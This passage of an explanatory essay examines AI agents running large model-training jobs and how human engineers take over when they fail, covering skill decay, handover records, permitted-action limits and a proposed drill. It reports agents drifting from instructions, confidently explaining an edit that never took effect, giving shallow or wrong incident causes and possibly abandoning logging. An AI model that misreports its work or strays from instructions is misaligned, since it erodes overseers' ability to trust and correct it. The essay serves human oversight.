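|---|---|---|
| Planted by researchers | learning rate that was far too high (Zhang, Lu and Deng) | the agent corrected it |
| New to the team, partly known elsewhere | two causes of slow training (*SIGMA*) | language models pointed to both |
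| New hardware faults | machines that differed from their peers (*SIGMA*) | agents searched for them, but nobody published a separate success rate |
| Unexpected fault in an agent's own experiments | a setting that other software kept changing | the agent missed it and a person found it |
| New to the whole field, on a large run | none in these sources | unknown |

The missed fault comes from an O'Reilly article in which an agent ran 40 small training experiments. After a while, its changes stopped helping. The person in charge searched the logs and found that a linter (a program that tidies code) had lowered one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after each save. The agent had checked its version history but not the file that actually ran. The human teams at Marin and OPT had made much the same mistake with settings they thought were active.

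Agents can now collect evidence across thousands of ranks, read unfamiliar code and repair many faults in ordinary software without help. On training clusters, they can find a machine that behaves differently from the others. It isn't publicly known how often they find the cause of a novel failure on a large run, though the leading companies probably have some idea from their own work.

To judge an agent, a team would need separate results for novel failures, including how often the agent confidently gave a wrong cause and how many hours people spent correcting those diagnoses. The overall recovery rate can be high even if the agent fixes no novel failures. For example, if a job has 100 failures and two are novel, a system that fixes only the routine ones still recovers from 98%.

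Old incidents, such as those in the OPT logbook and Marin's retrospectives, are a poor test of how well an agent diagnoses failures, because they are public and the model's training data may include the answers. A fair test needs recent or private failures. If an agent diagnosed nine out of ten such failures correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If new kinds of failure appear as often as Meta's research clusters gained new health checks, collecting ten would take more than a year.

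## Taking over a run that AI agents have managed

Marin's agent has to report an unclear failure to a person, who may know nothing about the run. Suppose a laboratory is training a model with 100 billion weights on 2,048 GPUs, and AI agents have managed the job for six weeks, or about 363,000 steps. On day 38 the training loss rose from 1.90 to 1.92 and stayed there. The agents skipped the batches around the rise, then replaced 16 machines, then halved the learning rate. After the last change, the loss dipped for half a day and then climbed back. On day 42 the agents page an engineer who has trained large models before but has never looked at this one.

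Taking over would have been easier for her on day 38. The run now uses different machines and a different learning rate, and the model has trained on different text, so she can't reproduce the original failure from the latest checkpoint. Repairs could easily accumulate like this. In two long trials of research agents, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that the agents could not effectively back out of a failing approach and drifted from their instructions.

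### What survives in files and in people

| What she needs to know | In files | In people | What may be gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the model | checkpoints | nothing | checkpoints from before the first repair |
| What changed, and when | settings, code versions, logs | nothing | the reasons |
| What text the model read | dataset lists, random seeds | nothing | proof that cached copies matched |
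| How optimizers, rounding and collectives behave | papers, other teams' logbooks | general theory | recent practice in applying it |
| How the training code works | source code | the parts that people wrote | familiarity with the parts that agents wrote |
| What is normal for this run | loss curves, test scores | experience of other runs | a sense of which oddities are harmless |
| What the agents ruled out | saved commands and results | nothing | ideas they dropped without a note |

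With deterministic software, she can rerun day 38 even though nobody remembers it, but she needs more than a checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues found that reproducing a chip's errors takes the exact model, checkpoint, workload and text that triggered them. Even with complete files, some stretches of a run may be impossible to replay exactly. For example, Marin moved its 32B run to an older type of chip partway through, and the two types probably rounded some sums differently.

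The engineer's general theory is still useful. She knows that a lower learning rate tends to reduce the loss for a while, which already explains the half-day dip.

The engineer taking over has no memory of this run. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators of industrial plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Half an hour won't be enough to catch up on six weeks of training. If the agents made ten changes a day, the log has 420 entries, which would take 14 hours to read at two minutes each. If only 30 of those changes are still in effect, she can read them in an hour, so a list of differences between the launch settings and the current ones is a good place to start. That list would miss a setting that was wrong for a week and then corrected, which may still have affected the weights.

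Some of the code may be new to everyone. Congdon argues that operators have read less and less of the software they run, because the amount of code is growing so quickly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only high-level help. Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Everyone then had to extend their program without an agent. The agent users did better overall, but worse once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version. Good code therefore helps whoever inherits it, even if they don't understand it at first, though a game this small is weak evidence about training code. People also understood agents' code better when it was simpler, so a team could ask its agents to keep the code simple.

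A sense of what is normal is the hardest thing to store. The spike that damaged Marin's run was smaller than many harmless ones before it. A newcomer would see all the spikes on the chart but wouldn't know which ones somebody had already investigated and dismissed.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft. She argues that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, because that knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Lectures without practical exercises don't replace it, and people recall it less easily if they seldom need it. Automation therefore removes the routine work that operators learned from and leaves them with the hardest cases. Bainbridge also reports a concern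 that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations would not have.

Training engineers are probably at that first stage now, since many of them learned by restarting failed jobs themselves. A rough calculation shows how quickly the practice could disappear. Llama 3's training run needed three significant interventions in 54 days, or one every 18 days. If six engineers share the on-call work, each handles one about every 108 days. If agents resolve nine out of ten, each engineer waits almost three years between interventions and handles only failures that the agents couldn't solve.

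More stable training also gives engineers less practice. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest trained on 17 trillion tokens, that finished training without a loss spike. An engineer who worked on all three completed runs would have had no loss spikes to practise on.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects evidence from other professions. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Pilots who rely on automation also retain their manual control better than the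 thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a concern for training runs because the work is almost all thinking.

There is much less evidence from software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and adds that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the basic skills. J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, warns that relying too much on AI can double recovery times, but the summary of his talk gives no data for this.

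Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it gets out of hand. In a training run, this could happen in the weeks before an engineer is called. Suppose that attention scores are slowly growing, and an agent cuts the learning rate by 5% whenever the gradient norm exceeds a limit. After 12 cuts, the learning rate is at 54% of its planned value. Each cut looked harmless and the gradient norm still looks normal, so the only visible trend is in the cuts. Teams should therefore set an alarm on how often and how much their agents intervene.

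Asking someone to watch the agents won't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### The argument for relying on records

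Google SRE's *AI in SRE* argues instead that artificially preserving "unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive and that engineers should move up to more abstract work. This is right about routine restarts, since nobody needs to practise replacing machines by hand. It is less convincing about diagnosis, because an engineer who designs the agents' tests still has to know which result would distinguish a bad chip from a bad batch of data.

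Agents can also keep much fuller records than engineers who write a logbook while on call. Marin's *run-research*, a set of instructions for agents that run long research projects, requires an entry for each experiment with the hypothesis, command, settings, result, interpretation and next action. It also requires an index of negative results and a label on each major claim as exploratory, replicated or stable. An engineer who inherited such a log could see which ideas had failed and how well the agents had tested the rest.

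A person taking over a training run can also have more time than Bainbridge's operators, who might have had minutes or seconds to act. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a training run can stop at a checkpoint without endangering anyone. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, and she thinks people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Pausing the 2,048-GPU job for a day would use about 49,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4% of the six weeks so far, and the laboratory could lend the GPUs to other jobs in the meantime.

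One researcher kept Marin's 32B run going alongside other projects, which is good evidence that an engineer can follow a run part-time but weak evidence that a stranger could take one over after six weeks. The main reason is that the researcher had followed the run all summer, with occasional advice from PhD students. The hardware was also unusually reliable. Google Open Source Blog mentions no unexplained hangs and no debugging of collectives, which took up so much time elsewhere, though Google makes the chips and had a reason to stress their reliability.

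### How earlier failures would have gone

The failures in earlier sections give some idea of which argument is right. A newcomer could have managed a takeover of Marin's run when its training loss shifted near step 190,000. The validation loss was flat, and the newcomer could have used the shuffle formula on file to calculate which documents the model was training on. PaLM's engineers learned about their spikes from replays, which don't depend on memory either. SmolLM3's slow learning was visible in a comparison with SmolLM2's saved scores, which an agent could make automatically at every checkpoint.

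Other cases would have been harder to take over. To explain ByteDance's slow GPUs, engineers had to know that a diagnostic program had run on them earlier. That program might not appear in the training job's records, so a handover also needs to include the machines' history. GPT-4.5's summation bug would probably have been the hardest to take over, because finding it required reading the code closely. If agents had written that code, there might have been no engineer already familiar with it.

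Marin's team started without QK-norm because its trial runs had gone smoothly, not because it had tested QK-norm itself. Its first account helps later readers by making this clear, and says the team had been "too proud, too foolish to try" QK-norm. The account also says that the Muon run went wrong a little later than the others and that this might be worth investigating. An agent's log should include such unexplained observations, along with the options the agent rejected without testing.

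In these cases, complete records would have replaced most of what people remembered about events. They would have helped less with noticing that something small was important, which is also the skill where Bainbridge's argument about practice is most convincing.

### Checking the agents' reasons

In the invented case, the decisive entry is from day 20. An agent had rewritten the data loader and noted that the new version was 3% faster and gave the same output. It had compared only the first 1,000 batches, which were identical. But on day 38 a cache filled up, and from then on the loader read the documents in the order they were stored.

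The engineer could find this without trusting the note. The validation loss had stayed flat until the agents halved the learning rate, so she suspects the training text. The settings show no change of dataset. She compares the documents that the old and new loaders would deliver at step 325,000 and finds that they differ. This check takes minutes on one machine and needs no training. It also explains why skipping batches and replacing machines did not help, since the new loader was still supplying the text. She would probably go back to the last checkpoint before the shift, with the old loader and the old learning rate, and lose about four days of training, or 200,000 GPU-hours.

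An agent can also be wrong about whether it made a change. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a tool for debugging software agents, describes a bug that kept an agent's edit from reaching the code even though the editing command had reported success. The agent could then give a sensible explanation of a change that was never made.

| What an agent may have written | What to check |
|---|---|
| "Update clipping is on." | the limit that the running optimizer reports, and how many updates it has clipped |
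| "The lower learning rate fixed the spike." | a rerun from the same checkpoint without the change |
| "Machine 17 was faulty." | whether the error came back on that machine after its removal |
| "The data has not changed." | fingerprints of the files that the job read, including cached copies |
| "The new code is equivalent." | which inputs the agent compared, and whether they cover the later steps |

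An engineer taking over a run needs to be most careful with the agents' explanations of causes. In a talk reported by The Register, Anthropic's Alex Palcuie described Claude mistaking a broken cache for a shortage of capacity. He also said its reports on past incidents were readable but shallow and missed the true causes. A well-written explanation can therefore mislead an engineer who is short of time.

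A long record isn't easy to understand either. In *AgentStepper*'s user study, people answered questions about what an agent had done. The median score was 64% with ordinary tools and 67% with the new debugger. Gan and Gan also cite research on automation bias in which both experts and beginners followed an aid's wrong advice, and training did not prevent this. The engineer should look at the measurements and write down the causes she suspects before she reads the agents' conclusions.

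### A handover procedure

Marin's *Babysit Job* requires each job to have a single monitoring owner, who must give the next owner the job's identifier, the latest error or signal, links to the charts and the information needed to resubmit the job. A separate file records the number of restarts. This is enough to keep a job running, but an engineer who has to explain a shift in the loss also needs the run's history. The agent's regular check covers only the last 15 minutes of logs, so it could miss a trend that develops over days.

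The procedure proposed here builds on Marin's two sets of instructions. For every change, the record should contain the fields in this table, which uses the data loader as its example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason and evidence | loading data takes 4% of each step; link to the measurements |
| Exact change | code versions before and after |
| Expected result | steps 3% faster, same documents at every position |
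| Test and its limits | first 1,000 batches identical; later batches not compared |
| Value in the running job | code version reported by each rank after the restart |
| Other changes in the same restart | none |
| Result after one day | steps 3% faster; validation loss as forecast |
| How to undo it | restore the old version; no conversion needed |
| Owner | the agent, and the person responsible for it |

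The line about the test's limits would have saved the most time in this case. The training software should fill in the exact change and the value in the running job, because an agent may be wrong about both or may stop following its logging instructions after a few weeks. The log should also include work on the machines, such as tests, repairs and new drivers.

The team can't keep every checkpoint. With FP32 weights and Adam's two averages, each one takes 12 bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes for this model. Saving one every half hour for six weeks would fill 2.4 petabytes. It is more practical to keep the last day's checkpoints, one from each earlier day, and one from just before every major change to the code, data, settings or hardware. With 40 such changes, the older checkpoints come to about 100 terabytes. No agent should be able to delete the checkpoint from before the first repair.

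The daily checkpoints matter because damage can start before any symptom appears. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a chip whose errors become visible about once in 10,000 steps can spoil ten or more checkpoints. At ten seconds a step, 10,000 steps take about 28 hours. If the software keeps only the last day's checkpoints, all of them may be damaged.

Before the run starts, the team should write down the loss it expects, so that a newcomer has some idea of what is normal. Marin did this for a later model, forecasting a loss of 2.252. On day 38, a forecast of the whole loss curve would be more useful than one of the final value. The team should also keep a small reference run that avoids the complicated parallel code. The team could repeat a short deterministic job every week on the same few machines with the current software. If the result changes by even one bit, something in the code or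 the hardware has changed, even if nobody recorded it.

Agents should have a limited list of permitted actions. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), Rao and Advani let a language model adjust a training run only through a fixed set of actions, which ordinary software checks first. The abstract for a talk planned for mid-December, *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (QCon AI, 2026), lists a closed set of actions and gradually increasing autonomy among the safeguards for agents on Microsoft's AI supercomputers.

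Any agent or engineer on duty should be allowed to pause the job, but only a named person should be able to restart it with a changed recipe. An unnecessary pause wastes fewer GPU-hours than letting a faulty run continue. In the invented case, the agents trained for four days after the shift, using as many GPU-hours as 96 unnecessary one-hour pauses would have wasted. Agents should also have to stop after two failed repairs of the same symptom, which is one more than Marin allows.

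When called in, the engineer first stops the agents from making further changes and saves the current state. She checks that the measurements are reliable, then reads the list of differences from the launch settings. Next she replays the original failure from before the first repair, without any of the repairs. She should ask the agents for more work only after these steps, and they can then do most of the searching and comparing. Liu and colleagues divide the work between agent and engineer in a similar way.

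### A proposed drill

A team could find out in advance whether its engineers can do this. None of the sources here reports trying the approach proposed below on a large training run.

Someone outside the on-call team hides a known fault in a small run or in a copy of an archived one. Agents that haven't been told about the fault then manage the run for a while. An engineer who hasn't seen the run gets the agents' records, the checkpoints and a few GPUs, and has to find the fault. The organisers measure how long she takes, how many tests she uses and how many wrong repairs she makes.

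All three measurements matter. Suppose one engineer pauses the 2,048-GPU job for five hours and finds the cause without trying a wrong repair. Another investigates for only three hours but tries two wrong repairs before finding the cause, each followed by 12 hours of training that the team has to discard. The first engineer uses about 10,000 GPU-hours and the second about 55,000, even though the second spends less time investigating.

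Rao and Advani planted faults in small runs to test an AI manager. They made a GPT-2-style model overfit, so that it got worse on new text late in training, and the manager's adjustments cut the final validation loss by 54.3% compared with the same run without them. The proposed drill would use similar faults to test people. A two-day run on eight GPUs takes 384 GPU-hours, less than 0.02% of what the six-week job has used, so the engineers' time would be the main expense.

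Some of the runs should have no fault, because an engineer who knows that something is wrong will search until she finds something to blame. Gan and Gan likewise consider false alarms together with missed errors in their framework. In other runs, the agents' records should contain a wrong explanation, stated confidently. Half the engineers could receive the same records without the agents' conclusions, which would show whether those conclusions help or mislead.

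The drill would also give engineers practice. US rules require an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings within the last 90 days, and a reactor operator to work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter. One drill per engineer per quarter would be a modest equivalent. Waiting until skills have noticeably declined is risky because training takes time to work. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to work, so the team must start with 37% more skill than the minimum.

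The results would be imprecise. If six out of eight engineers found the cause, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. A team could still learn a lot from individual attempts, for example if three engineers in a row couldn't tell which settings were active.

The drill's main weakness is that a planted fault isn't truly new. Somebody had to think of it, and engineers may recognise it from a published account. Bainbridge makes the same objection to simulators, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She suggests training general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The organisers could therefore use another team's private incidents, or combine two faults whose symptoms overlap. They could also score whether the engineer predicted the result of each test before running it.

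The failures that reach a person will be those that the agents couldn't solve, whereas the agents might fix an ordinary planted bug in minutes. The organisers should therefore give each fault to their current agents first and keep only the ones they can't solve. They would have to repeat this whenever the agents improve, and might eventually struggle to invent faults that are hard enough.

A poor result would therefore be more informative than a good one. Engineers who can't find a known fault planted in a small run, with complete records and no deadline, are unlikely to find a new one in a large run, but those who do find it may still miss a cause that nobody thought to plant.
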